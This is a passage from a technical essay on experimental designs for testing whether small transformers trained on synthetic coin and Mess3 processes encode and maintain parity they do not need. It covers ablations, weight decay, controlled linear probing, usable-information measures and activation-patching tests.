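The table omits the twin process because parity is useful there at almost every position. Parity over a short sequence requires a count of the ones, as Majority does, so the twin should remain learnable under myopic training. If it doesn't, the network was probably computing parity in stages, with later positions reusing earlier results.

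For the plain coin, closing a route should make no difference. If parity is decodable after ordinary training but not after myopic training, something must have rewarded it, and the experimenter should check for repeated training sequences or an error in the generator.

The *on* and *off* sequences occupy the same positions, so untying by position would not isolate the *off* sequences. The simplest alternative is to train a second network on *off* sequences alone. An influence estimate can also separate the two modes within one network. Influence is an inner product, so the experimenter can split the gradient into the parts from the *on* losses and the *off* losses. If sharing explains the parity in *off* sequences, all of its influence should come from the *on* losses.

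In the query process, the combined ablation is more informative than changing the data. It keeps the sequences the same but removes every training signal that favours parity from the weights that process the tosses. If parity can still be decoded at the tosses, the gradient did not put it there, so it must come from the initial weights or the tokens themselves. The weights at *ask* would have to compute parity from toss vectors that were not trained to be readable. The myopic, untied networks' 96 per cent accuracy on Majority suggests that this is feasible for a simple count, but the experimenter should confirm that the replies are still correct.

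In the delayed-reply process, the second set of weights still has to predict the replies to marks at positions 8 and 9. It can read the parity from those marks, so it doesn't need to compute parity at its own marks. But if it learns to recompute the parity when the reply is due, parity may remain at positions 10 to 12 despite the ablation.

### Histories that the network never merged

A network with random weights maps almost every history to a different vector. A variable that no route rewards can therefore be present from the start, and the question is whether training removes it.

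Next-token loss does not constrain the parts of a network's vector that the output layer ignores. Hong (2026) gives a simple formal example in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*. The network's vector has two parts, T and s. T determines the distribution of the next token, while s drifts at random. The output layer ignores s, so the network can reach the lowest possible loss however far s drifts. Hong is mainly concerned with models that run several steps on their own vectors without emitting tokens, where errors in s would accumulate.

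Merging histories with different next-token distributions raises the loss. Hong gives the increase as the average divergence between the true distributions and the merged one. For the twin process, this is essentially the loss saved by tracking parity. Hong's definitions concern only the next token, so s could be either deferred or idle. The example therefore shows only that surplus information at a given position doesn't raise the loss, not that a network will keep information that has no use at any position.

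After the last layer of Wu and colleagues' trained networks, the vector at each position still held that position's own sine and many of the earlier inputs. The position's output needed none of these in that form, and only the output layer removed them.

A network can fail to merge histories in its vectors or in its predictions. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) measures the second kind of failure, which it calls entanglement, as the average variance of a model's prediction over histories that share the same trace of the current search. For the parity coin, the corresponding quantity is the variance of p̂ over all histories of a given length. A prediction of ½ + d raises the loss about 2d² nats above the optimum, so this variance limits how close the network can get to optimal loss (own derivation). Encoding a detached variable doesn't raise the loss in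 this way, because the predictions stay the same while the vectors differ.

### How far and how long to train

An experimenter should therefore train the coin network very close to the optimum. X's tolerance of 0.02 nats would allow predictions that are typically off by 0.1, for example 0.6 after Even histories and 0.4 after Odd ones. Further training should correct such errors, and parity in the activations of a network that makes them would not be evidence of detachment. An excess loss of 0.0001 nats limits the typical deviation to 0.007 (own calculation).

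Even at that loss, the vectors may keep the variable indefinitely. Weight decay is the usual way to counter this during training. In its common form, it multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ the decay strength. The gradient rebuilds weights that lower the loss, and the others shrink. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, a weight that does not lower the loss keeps 74 per cent of its size after 3,000 steps, the length of the Majority runs, and 0.005 per cent after 100,000 (own calculation). Weight decay would therefore have little effect in a short run.

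A linear probe may still decode a variable that has shrunk, because it can multiply a faint signal by a large number. But parity should fade faster than most variables. In a layer with a smooth activation function and small inputs, the part of the output that depends on the parity of n tosses comes from a product of all n inputs. If the weights into the layer shrink to 74 per cent of their original size, this part falls to about 5 per cent for ten tosses, while a record of any single toss falls only to 74 per cent (own derivation). Training the same network with and without weight decay would show whether an unneeded variable persists only because nothing removes it.

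The optimiser can also disturb the encoding of variables that no route reinforces. Adam, which Rofin and colleagues used, divides each weight's update by the typical size of its recent gradients. If those gradients contain only sampling noise, the weight still moves by roughly the learning rate at each step, in a random direction. At a learning rate of 0.001, it would drift by about 0.05 over 3,000 steps and by about 1 over a million, which is large compared with typical initial weights (own estimate). This drift may create or destroy a weak encoding of parity. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training reduces the drift.

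Saving the network at regular intervals helps distinguish these explanations. If parity is decodable at initialisation and then fades, the network probably started with a surplus that training removed. If parity becomes more decodable as the network improves at a useful task, a by-product or circuit sharing is more likely. Timing alone can't show which explanation is right, because networks may also learn temporary solutions early in training.

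### Width and the number of runs

A wider network has more room for information it doesn't need. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026) proposes that in an ordinary transformer, storing information for later tokens interferes with predicting the next one, because both use the same vectors. The paper's variant uses separate streams for storage and prediction. At 1.6 billion parameters, it matched the loss of an ordinary transformer trained on 47 billion tokens, using 2.6 times fewer tokens.

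If storage and prediction do compete, surplus information indirectly worsens prediction when space is short. The plain coin creates no such competition, because its optimal prediction is constant. The combined Mess3-and-coin process is more suitable, but its useful beliefs occupy only two dimensions, so a network with 64 numbers per position has ample space. Comparing widths of, say, 4, 16 and 64 would test whether parity disappears as space runs out. A narrow network might also lack parity because it cannot compute it, so each width needs its own twin (own assessment).

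Because an unrewarded variable can appear by chance, a single run is weak evidence either way. If n independently initialised networks all fail to encode parity, the true share of runs that would encode it could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), at 95 per cent confidence. This upper limit is 45 per cent for five runs, 26 per cent for ten and 14 per cent for twenty. Ruling out a share above 5 per cent takes 59 runs (own calculation), which is feasible for networks this small.

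### Predicting several tokens

Training the network to predict tokens further ahead as well as the next one, known as multi-token prediction, could put more pressure on it to merge histories. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) argues from a linearised model of training that this objective pulls together the vectors of histories that lead to the same later token. The paper tests this on taxi routes through Manhattan, comparing pairs of routes that had reached the same junction with the same destination. If the rest of a route depends only on the junction and destination, both histories share a causal state.

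| Training objective | Similarity of vectors | Agreement of continuations | Precision in telling different states apart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Next token | 0.693 | 0.108 | 0.357 |
| Next 8 tokens | 0.820 | 0.114 | 0.293 |
| Next 8 tokens, with added constraints | 0.851 | 0.143 | 0.285 |

The first column is the cosine similarity of the final-layer vectors, and the second is the share of continuations generated from one route that were also plausible under the model after the other route. The added constraints tie each predicted vector to the vector the network later produces and to the embedding of the correct token.

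Next-token training merged equivalent histories poorly. Predicting eight tokens made the vectors for these histories more similar, but it barely changed how well their continuations agreed, and it made the model worse at telling different states apart. In a related test on artificial graphs, the probability the model assigned to legal moves fell slightly, from 0.995 to 0.985, when it predicted four tokens instead of one.

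This is weaker evidence for detached representations than it may seem. For equivalent histories, the continuations differed as well as the vectors, so at least part of the difference was a prediction error. We also can't tell from a cosine of 0.693 what the remaining difference encodes.

There is little reason to expect multi-token prediction to remove parity for the fair coin. With two possible tokens, each prediction depends on a single number, its log-odds. If a network predicts four tokens ahead, the loss can therefore pull vectors together in at most four of perhaps 64 directions at any point. Parity can survive in the remaining directions (own derivation).

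In the query process, the chance that the token after next is *even* is q if the parity is now Even and 0 if it is Odd. Parity is therefore directly useful at every toss when the network is trained to predict two tokens, and knowing it lowers the loss on the second token by q ln 2, or 0.069 nats for q = 0.1 (own derivation). Training on two tokens should make parity more decodable at the tosses of a query-trained network but leave a coin-trained network unchanged. This increase may be small if the query-trained network already stores parity there after ordinary training. In a long path-finding task, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that next-token and multi-token models both encoded a good deal about distant tokens.

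### Predicting the next vector

Teoh and colleagues' extra objective, predicting the next final-layer vector from the current one and the next token, had a clearer effect on taxi data. All their models always chose legal next turns. When two routes met at the same junction with the same destination, the next-token model produced identical continuations in 65 per cent of cases and the model with the extra objective in 71 per cent. The extra objective also reduced the effective number of dimensions in the final-layer vectors from 160.1 to 52.7. Multi-token prediction reduced it nearly as much, to 57.7, but its continuations matched in only 64 per cent of cases, so fewer dimensions don't guarantee more consistent continuations.

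The extra objective allows an idle variable in the vector and could even encourage one. Suppose the vector at one toss happens to encode parity and the vector before it doesn't. The earlier vector then can't predict the later one accurately. Teoh and colleagues treat the later vector as a fixed target because they found this improved performance. Training can therefore reduce the prediction error only by making the earlier vector more informative, which means adding parity to it. Parity now helps with the extra objective, though it still doesn't help predict tokens. If the target weren't fixed, training could also reduce the error by deleting parity from the later vector (own derivation).

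Training coin networks with and without the extra objective would test this prediction. Ordinary next-token training should remain the main condition, because a network trained with the extra objective could represent parity in order to predict its own vectors. Teoh and colleagues report that the error in predicting the next vector sometimes rose during training and that how it changed depended on the optimiser, so any comparison should use the same optimiser and several seeds.

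## Decoding the variable against adequate controls

After training the coin network, its twin and the other controls, the experimenter has to find out whether the coin network's vectors encode parity. Mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity provides about another, is a poor measure for this because nearly every network gets the maximum score, including networks with random weights.

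### Why mutual information cannot settle the question

A network computes its vectors from the tokens alone, so the vectors can't contain more information about parity than the tokens do, and in general they don't contain less. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a transformer with random initial weights almost surely gives any two different inputs different final vectors, and that this remains true after any finite number of gradient-descent steps. The theorem assumes smooth activation functions such as GELU, so it doesn't cover the ReLU networks that Shai and colleagues trained. For a small process, though, the experimenter can check this by comparing every pair of vectors. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible histories, which makes 523,776 pairs. Nikolaou and colleagues ran billions of such comparisons on six language models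 and found no matches.

If no two histories share a vector, each vector determines the parity of its history. The mutual information between vector and parity is then one bit, both before and after training. Conditioning on the causal state doesn't change this, because the coin process has only one causal state.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, ran into the same problem with natural language. They define probing as estimating mutual information. Any probe's average loss gives a lower bound on it, so they recommend the most accurate probe available, however complex. But they prove that the vectors of the language model BERT contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself, provided no two contexts produce the same vector. They conclude that the field needs a formal definition of "ease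 of extraction". *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also locates the difficulty in extraction, because the vectors determine the text uniquely but computing it efficiently is hard.

### Information that a limited decoder can use

A probe may score well because it learns the task itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced *control tasks* to test for this. Each word type receives a random label that it keeps in every sentence, and the same kind of probe learns to predict these labels. Because the labels are arbitrary, success on them measures the probe's capacity to memorise. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were about as accurate as multilayer ones and more selective.

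Pimentel and colleagues answered that a probe that learns the task and a vector that encodes it are the same in terms of information. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) instead measured the effort of decoding as the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the vectors, including the bits that describe the probe. A probe that merely memorises the labels saves no bits, because describing it takes about as many bits as listing the labels.

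*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) supplies the definition that suits idle variables best. An encrypted message has high mutual information with the sender's plans, but it is no use to a reader who can't break the cipher. The definition therefore starts from a family V of permitted decoders. The *usable information* about Y in R is

I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)

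Here H_V(Y | R) is the lowest average of −log₂ f[r](y) that any decoder f in V can reach, where f[r](y) is the probability that f assigns to the correct value y after receiving r. H_V(Y) is the same quantity for decoders that receive no input.

If V contains every function, usable information equals mutual information. If V contains only logistic regressions, ten raw tosses contain zero usable bits about their parity, because parity is uncorrelated with every toss and the best regression always predicts a probability of one half (own derivation). A network that computes parity and stores it along one direction raises the usable information to nearly one bit, even though computation cannot increase mutual information.

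The choice of V matters a great deal. *Use and usability* (2026), a survey of concepts of representation, points out that whether a format is "usable" always depends on the decoder's capacities, and that with a specialised enough decoder one could say the retina represents the identity of objects. "Usable" refers to the experimenter's decoder, so it implies nothing about the network's later layers. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) separates information a system represents from information its later computations use, and only interventions can test for use.

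### Training and scoring within a causal state

An idle variable may correlate with something the network needs. A probe could then succeed by reading the useful quantity. A within-state probe prevents this:

1. Sort the histories by causal state and position.
2. In each group, hold out some of the histories, together with every copy of them.
3. Fit the probe on the rest of the group.
4. Score it on the held-out histories and average over groups, weighting each group by its probability.

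For the parity coin, the groups are the positions, and Rofin and colleagues likewise fitted a separate probe at each position and layer. In the Mess3-and-coin process, each ten-token Mess3 history makes a group of 1,024 toss sequences. In split Mess3 with α = 1, a group contains the histories of one length that end in the same token. Only histories ending in A have a copy to decode. With δ = 0.05, 39 per cent of the ten-token histories that end in A have been in A since the first token (own calculation). Their tokens don't reveal the copy unless the starting state does, so the experimenter should drop them or use a longer window.

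When groups are too small to fit a probe for each, a single probe with a separate constant for each group also works, as long as it is scored within groups. Fitting this probe on some Mess3 histories and scoring it on others also tests whether parity lies along the same direction regardless of the belief.

Step 2 is easy to get wrong. A transformer's vector at position 5 depends only on the first five tokens, so 10,000 random coin sequences produce only 32 different vectors there. A random split of the sequences puts all 32 in both the training set and the test set. In the Mess3-and-coin process, parity depends only on the tosses, so the experimenter should hold out whole toss sequences. Otherwise the probe could memorise the parity of a toss sequence paired with one Mess3 history and reproduce it when the same tosses are paired with another.

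Riechers and colleagues partly addressed this by merging duplicate prefixes before their regression. They used ten-fold cross-validation only to choose the regularisation strength, then fitted and scored the final map on all the data. One of their processes has two tokens, so their eight-token window allows at most 510 histories, and the four joined layers supply 256 numbers for each. With weak regularisation, such a fit could explain about half the variance of a random target (own calculation). Their result withstands this concern because the same regression, with the same number of inputs, did much worse on untrained networks. All their runs used a single random seed.

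### Adding the vectors to what is already known

Comparing a probe on the vectors with a probe on some baseline can mislead even when both are accurate. In the latch, for example, 80 per cent of tokens are *blank*. Suppose a network stores the latest marker only when it is more than four tokens old. A decoder that sees the last four tokens is right about 80 per cent of the time, and one that sees only the network's vector about 70 per cent. The lower score suggests that the vector adds nothing to the tokens, yet a decoder given both is always right (own example).

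Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by training one probe on the baseline B alone and another on B joined to the vector R. The difference in their losses estimates the usable information about Y in R beyond B:

I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R)

In the language model RoBERTa, ordinary baseline subtraction suggested that information about parts of speech decays in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already available from the word itself decays, and that the rest persists into much deeper layers.

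The within-state probe is the case in which B is the causal state and each state has its own probe. B can also include other quantities. For the coin, it should include the log-odds of the network's own prediction, because small prediction errors can leave a trace of parity in the vectors, and that trace would otherwise count toward the probe's score (own proposal).

### When the beliefs are continuous

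Split Mess3 with α < 1 has no groups of histories with identical beliefs, so the experimenter has to remove the minimal belief's contribution by regression. The target is D, the difference between the beliefs in A₁ and A₂. The experimenter predicts D from the beliefs in A, B and C, subtracts the prediction, and probes the activations for what remains.

D can't be larger than the belief in A, so its relation to the minimal belief is curved. Removing only a linear prediction of D would leave the curved part, which the causal state supplies, and a probe could pass by reading it. If every history has its own minimal belief, D is an exact function of that belief, so removing a completely flexible prediction would leave nothing to decode.

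The experimenter therefore has to choose a resolution, meaning the difference below which two beliefs count as equal. A sensible choice is the error with which a probe recovers the minimal belief from the same network, because the network can hardly be using smaller differences. The experimenter should report the result at several resolutions, since it may depend on this choice. I would use this version only as a supplement to the Mess3-and-coin process, which doesn't require choosing a resolution (own derivation and assessment).

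### What each baseline excludes

The table lists the comparisons needed to support a claim of detachment, and the result expected in each from a linear probe for the parity of ten tosses (own derivations).

| Baseline | Rival explanation it tests | Expected result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same network before training | architecture and random weights | close to zero bits |
| Raw tokens and token counts | the input itself | zero bits |
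| Labels shuffled within each group | leaks between training and test data | zero bits |
| Parities of other sets of tosses | a general supply of complex functions | about 6 per cent of the variance at most, on average |
| A network trained on a process without the variable | side effects of training in general | close to zero bits |

An untrained network is one control. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), a study of models for brain recordings, pairs every probe of a trained model with an identical probe of the same architecture at random initialisation. For the coin, the best choice is the network saved just before the first training step, because the trained network started from those same weights and the experimenter can compare the two run by run.

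One control is a classifier trained on the raw tokens. *Excess Separability* (2026), which concerns test questions that leak into training data, calls for the strongest classifier that surface features allow. This is too strict for parity, because the tokens determine the answer and a strong enough classifier is always right. The classifier on the tokens should instead belong to the same family as the probe on the vectors. The form of the input also matters, since a logistic regression learns nothing about parity when the count of ones is a single numeric input, but predicts it perfectly when each possible count has its own input.

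A probe can predict parity with above-chance accuracy without decoding it. A linear classifier can implement the rule "answer Odd if there are at least five ones", which is right for 638 of the 1,024 ten-toss histories, or 62 per cent (own calculation). An accuracy of 60 per cent is therefore no evidence that parity is represented. Scoring in bits avoids the problem, because the count does not improve logistic regression's average score. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, gives a related warning about bracket depth, the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones. A linear probe can compute depth from any vector that contains these two counts, and in Jiang's transformers depth was fully decodable after the first layer.

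*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles labels only among vectors from the same position, separately in each fold of the data. This preserves any link between label and position, so the gap between the real and shuffled scores measures what the probe reads beyond position. For idle variables, shuffling within groups that share both position and causal state measures what the probe reads beyond those two factors. Beating shuffled labels is only weak evidence, however. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) notes that labels drawn independently for each token stay at chance on held-out data by construction, so they provide only a minimum baseline. If a probe trained on such labels scores clearly above chance, information has leaked between the training and held-out data.

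*Functions of equal complexity.* Hewitt and Liang's control, which assigns a random label to each word type, has no direct counterpart here because the coin has only two tokens. Other two-state machines don't provide a suitable control either. If each token switches the state or leaves it unchanged, the machine tracks the parity of the ones, the zeros or the position, or it tracks nothing. If at least one token resets the state, the state depends mainly on recent tokens and is much easier to decode.

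A better set of controls consists of the parities of the tosses at chosen positions, for example all but the third. Ten tosses allow 1,023 such functions, counting the full parity. Each is balanced, and no two are correlated. A linear probe on 64 numbers can form at most 64 independent combinations of those numbers, so the shares of variance it explains across all 1,023 functions add up to at most 64. The average share is therefore at most 6.3 per cent for any network. The regression can cover all 1,024 possible histories, so these shares have no sampling error.

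Fifty-five of the functions leave out only one or two tosses, so they are nearly as complex as the full parity. Two of these are the parities from one and two tosses ago, which a network that tracks parity might keep. If the full parity is much easier to decode than the other 53, the network favours it specifically. Attention that weights all positions equally also favours the full parity, so the experimenter should make the same comparison in the untrained network (own derivation).

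One control is a network trained on a process without the variable. The process must use the same tokens but generate different data, as the Golden Mean process does. The plain coin is unsuitable because it generates the same data as the parity coin. Running the control network on fair-coin sequences shows whether learning to predict any binary sequence makes parity decodable.

### Linear and nonlinear probes

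For the parity coin, the linear probe should be the main test. A probe with one hidden layer of ten ReLU units can itself compute parity from the number of ones, and a transformer computes that number with a single uniform attention head. A nonlinear probe would therefore succeed on a network that had only counted the ones.

A common nonlinear probe design has 64 hidden units. On a 64-number vector, it has 4,225 adjustable parameters (own calculation), about four times the number of ten-toss histories, so it could memorise the training labels. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) compares a nonlinear probe of this width with a linear one by subtracting the linear probe's selectivity from the nonlinear probe's. A negative difference indicates that the extra capacity picked up spurious correlations.

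*Excess Separability* notes that a failed linear probe is only weak evidence that the variable is absent. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes how a strongly nonlinear code can hold much information but little that a linear decoder can use. Even if the probe finds parity in the twin, the coin network might encode it differently.

Nonlinear probes are more informative about the permutation state. In a long sequence, token counts narrow the state to about three arrangements, so a probe that is right much more than a third of the time must have access to information about token order. Training the same nonlinear probe on the raw tokens then shows how much of that accuracy could come from the probe's own computation.

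### One layer or all of them

The beliefs in Random-Random-XOR were decodable only from all the layers joined together, so a search for parity should include the joined vector as well as each layer. But the joined vector has 256 numbers instead of 64, which lets a linear probe fit parities better on average. The ceiling on the average variance explained across the 1,023 parities rises from 6.3 to 25 per cent. The probe also takes more bits to describe. At 8 bits per coefficient, a probe on one layer takes 520 bits and a probe on four joined layers takes 2,056, about twice the 1,024 bits needed to send 1,024 parity labels directly (own calculations).

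If the probe succeeds only on the joined vector, the result also supports a narrower claim. The probe can weight each layer's vector separately, whereas a later layer of the network receives only their running sum. Parity might then be present at the position even though no single layer represents it linearly.

In a transformer that Jiang trained to output the running parity, parity became easier to decode from layer to layer. Because parity was the training target, this result suggests where parity may appear when a network needs it, but is not evidence about parity that a network represents without using. Jiang also warns that software libraries don't all store the same vector under the same name. In one common implementation, the last item in the list of layer outputs has already passed through the final normalisation.

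Trying many layers and positions produces high scores by luck. With five layers and ten positions, the best of 50 independent probes performing at chance would score about 51 per cent on 10,000 histories and about 55 per cent on 512 (own calculation). *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* chooses the layer on validation data and scores it once on test data. It uses the best test score only to measure how much choosing the layer on test data would have inflated the result.

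### How many histories the parity coin needs

With ten tosses, the experimenter can hold out 512 of the 1,024 histories. If the probe performs at chance, its held-out accuracy has a standard error of √(0.25/512) = 0.022. A probe on the four joined layers has 257 coefficients, which are fitted to the other 512 histories. With that many coefficients, it can fit about half of all possible labellings of 512 points without error (own calculation). A perfect training score is therefore no evidence that the layers represent parity, and the held-out accuracy will be erratic without regularisation.

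Two features of this small set can push the held-out score below 50 per cent. First, if the held-out half contains more Even histories, the training half contains more Odd ones, and a probe that has learned only this imbalance will predict Odd and be wrong on most held-out histories. Holding out equal numbers of each prevents this. Second, changing any single toss reverses the parity, so the ten histories most similar to a held-out one all have the opposite label, and a decoder that generalises by similarity will tend to be wrong. For the latch, similar histories usually share the same latest marker, so similarity alone can instead make the held-out score high (own derivations).

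Longer histories make the test more precise. There are 1,048,576 possible histories of 20 tosses. If the experimenter draws 10,000 for training and another 10,000 for testing, about 95 of the test histories will also be in the training set, and removing them barely shrinks the test set. The standard error at chance is √(0.25/10,000) = 0.005, so the 95 per cent interval extends about one percentage point either way (own calculations). But the network must have been trained on windows of that length, and its twin must have learned to track parity through the twentieth toss. If the twin can track parity only through the tenth toss, the complete set of ten-toss histories is the better test.

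The 0.005 applies to one trained network. It excludes variation between networks that started from different random weights, which is usually the larger source of uncertainty. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.03 across seeds, the mean of ten runs has a standard error of about 0.01. The number of runs then limits the experiment's precision, because drawing more test histories will barely reduce that error (own calculation).

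### What size of effect would count

With 10,000 test histories, an accuracy of 51.5 per cent is three standard errors above chance. For a probe that is equally confident in every prediction, that accuracy corresponds to less than 0.001 bits of information out of the one bit available. The result would be statistically significant, but so little information would hardly count as a representation.

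| Accuracy | Usable information, bits |
| --- | --- |
| 55% | 0.007 |
| 60% | 0.03 |
| 68% | 0.10 |
| 75% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.53 |

A reasonable threshold is 0.1 bits more than the best baseline, measured on held-out histories at a position where the twin network easily exceeds the same threshold. The figure is a convention, but it is a tenth of the available information, well above what sampling error or a small prediction error would produce. For a null result, the whole confidence interval should lie below 0.1 bits. If the interval includes the threshold, more runs are needed (own proposal and calculations).

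The experimenter should write down this threshold before training the coin network, along with the probe family, the regularisation, the positions and the rule for choosing a layer. Each of these choices can move a weak result across the threshold. It is best to settle them on the twin network, as with the number of training steps, because tuning there can't favour either answer for the coin.

Each run should be judged separately, since an average can hide differences between runs. If two of twenty networks encode parity perfectly and the other eighteen are at chance, the mean accuracy is 55 per cent, which looks like a faint encoding in all twenty. The two networks would be worth studying individually, first to check whether parity was already decodable from their initial weights.

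## Testing whether the network maintains and can use the variable

A probe that decodes parity well above every baseline shows that the vectors carry it in an easily read form, but not that the network uses it. Researchers usually test for use by changing the representation and checking whether the output changes. This test doesn't work for an idle variable. When a network predicts the fair coin perfectly, it outputs ½ after both Even and Odd histories, so flipping its parity doesn't change its predictions.

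Belief patching, the causal test that Ehrlich and colleagues applied to their interacting generators, illustrates the problem. They paired each of 1,024 sequences at random with a donor sequence. At the last position, they changed the final layer's vector so that it encoded the donor's belief about one generator and the original belief about the other. They then compared the network's next-token distribution with the target, which is the forecast of an ideal observer who holds that mixture of beliefs. Their score is

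1 − D(edited output, target) / D(unedited output, target)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. A perfect edit scores 1, and an edit with no effect scores 0. For a loop between a Mess3 generator and a simpler two-state one, the edits scored about 0.98. Moving the belief only part of the way towards the donor's moved the forecast part of the way too, and closed 81 to 99 per cent of the gap at every step.

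With an idle variable, the target is the prediction the network already makes, so the denominator is zero apart from the network's own errors. Ehrlich and colleagues excluded edits whose target was too close to the original prediction to judge. That rule kept 70 to 78 per cent of their cases, but it would exclude every edit to the parity of a fair coin (own derivation). The experimenter therefore has to look for the effect somewhere other than the next-token prediction.

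### Following a change to later positions

A network can encode a variable without maintaining it. Ehrlich and colleagues cite work by Pereira and Zuidema in which models encoded a faithful world model but lost it in the course of a long reasoning trace. If the coin network maintains parity, a change at one toss should reach the later tosses and follow the generator's rule on the way, in which a 0 keeps the parity and a 1 switches it. The propagation test has four steps (own design):

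1. Choose a toss and a layer, below the last one, where the probe decodes parity.
2. Shift the vector there so that it encodes the opposite parity.
3. Feed the network more tosses and let the later positions read the edited vector.
4. Decode parity at the later positions, using probes fitted to unedited runs.

Suppose the history is 1, 1, 0, 1, so the parity is Odd, and the experimenter changes it to Even at the fourth toss. The table shows what the probe should find afterwards (own derivation).

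| Tosses after the edit | No edit | Network updates the edited parity | Network copies the edited parity | Network recounts the tosses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Odd | Even | Even | Odd |
| 0, 1 | Even | Odd | Even | Even |

Some of the later tosses must be 1s, because after a 0, a network that copies an earlier vector gives the same result as one that applies the rule.

The direction that best reads a variable may work poorly for changing it. Ehrlich and colleagues found that inverting their probes produced poor edits, apparently because probes sometimes pick up faint directions that track the belief but have little effect. They instead fitted the reverse regression, from beliefs to vectors. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, had the same problem with a 48-layer transformer that had learned to predict turns from random taxi routes through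 Manhattan. To make the network behave as if the taxi were at another intersection, they used the difference between the mean vector at that intersection and the overall mean. This worked in 93.0 per cent of 200 test scenes, while probe directions worked in at most 59.0 per cent.

For parity, both recipes give the same displacement, which is the mean vector over Odd histories minus the mean over Even histories at the same position. From the second position onwards, each toss in the history is a 1 equally often in both groups, so any linear record of a single toss cancels out of the displacement (own derivation).

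Ehrlich and colleagues' belief patching can't show propagation, because they edited the last layer at the last position, where no other position could read the change. Beckmann and colleagues tested a single step of propagation. They inserted the direction for one intersection into a short prompt, fed the network a turn, and checked which of 4,516 intersection directions grew most at the next position. The intersection to which the turn leads ranked first for 76.6 per cent of 8,934 streets and in the top five for 93.3 per cent. The network thus updated a taxi location that it had not reached by any route. This shows that the method can work, but because the taxi's location matters for prediction, it doesn't show that networks update idle variables. The inserted direction was also up to four times its typical length.

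Belief patching sometimes failed even for beliefs that affect the next token. Two of Ehrlich and colleagues' loops contained a generator called the simple nonunifilar source. In three cases, edits in these loops closed between 69 and 90 per cent of the gap between the output and its target. In a fourth, they moved the output farther from the target, and Ehrlich and colleagues don't know why. A failed edit in the coin network is therefore uninformative unless the same kind of edit works where parity is useful.

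The delayed-reply process provides that check, because flipping the parity at the *mark* should reverse the reply three tokens later. The experimenter also needs to apply a random displacement of the same length, which should not change the later parities. In the coin network, the forecasts should stay at ½ throughout. If they change, either the edit has changed something besides parity or the network's predictions depend on parity.

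The network's depth limits how far a change can travel from toss to toss. In a four-layer network, an edit after the first layer leaves only three layers for successive updates, so the experimenter should check the first few tosses after the edit before concluding that nothing propagates (own derivation).

The most likely reason for a null result is that the network counts the tosses again at every position. Beckmann and colleagues tested for this in their taxi network and found that it instead used its own earlier estimates of the taxi's location. Attention reads an earlier position through a key, which determines how much weight the position gets, and a value, which supplies the content. The researchers removed the information about the taxi's location from the keys and values of all past moves, held everything else about the past fixed, and reran only the final position. On rides of 27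 to 34 moves, the accuracy of decoding the current intersection fell from 99.8 to 14.8 per cent. Removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect, and removing the directions that encode the past moves reduced accuracy only to 99.0 per cent.

The same experiment works for the coin: the experimenter removes the direction of the parity displacement from the keys and values of all earlier tosses, then decodes parity at the latest one. If accuracy collapses, the network relied on stored parities. If it doesn't, the network probably recounts the tosses each time, which would mean that parity is encoded at each toss but not maintained between them. Recounting is more likely in short sequences. In the taxi network, the same removal left 69.2 per cent accuracy on rides of two to four moves, but only 14.2 per cent on rides of 43 to 60.

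### Asking a question that training never asked

The second test looks for an effect of parity on the output in a situation that never arises in training. It needs a process in which *ask* and its truthful reply, *even* or *odd*, occur only in *on* sequences, and *off* sequences contain only tosses. Parity then doesn't help predict the next token in *off* sequences. After training, the experimenter appends *ask* to an *off* sequence and compares the probabilities the network assigns to *even* and *odd* (own design).

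The process assigns this input zero probability, so training defines no correct answer to it. Baltieri and colleagues analyse such queries for an agent coupled to an environment. In their example, one action resets a hidden bit to a random value, another holds it fixed, and each observation is a noisy reading of the bit. An observer that must predict readings after any number of consecutive holds needs infinitely many predictive states, because each new reading can refine its belief about the bit. But if the agent never holds more than twice in a row, finitely many states are enough to predict everything that happens. A model could predict those interactions perfectly without defining a prediction for a third consecutive hold. Likewise, a network that answers *ask* correctly after an *off* sequence has done more than its training required.

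A correct answer doesn't show that the network stored parity at the toss positions, because it may have recounted the tosses at the *ask* position. Blocking attention from *ask* to everything except the latest toss would prevent this, but the block itself might cause a wrong answer. Attention weights sum to one, so the latest toss would get far more weight than it ever had in training.

Replacing the earlier tosses is safer than blocking them. Suppose the tosses are 1, 1, 0, 1, whose parity is Odd. At *ask*, the experimenter replaces the keys and values of the first three tosses with those from a donor sequence that begins 1, 0, 0, and keeps the original fourth toss. The vector at the fourth toss was computed before the swap, so any parity stored there is still Odd, and a network that uses it answers *odd*. A network that counts the tosses at *ask* finds two ones and answers *even*. The donor's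 first three tosses must differ in parity from the original's, so that the two explanations always predict opposite answers (own derivation).

If the answer depends on the vector at the fourth toss, that vector might hold the number of ones rather than the parity. Adding the parity displacement to it should reverse the answer if *ask* reads the parity directly, but not if *ask* computes the parity from a stored count.

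The test can also fail for reasons unrelated to storage:

- The network may put most of its probability on tosses, because in *off* sequences it has never seen anything else. Only the ratio between *even* and *odd* matters.
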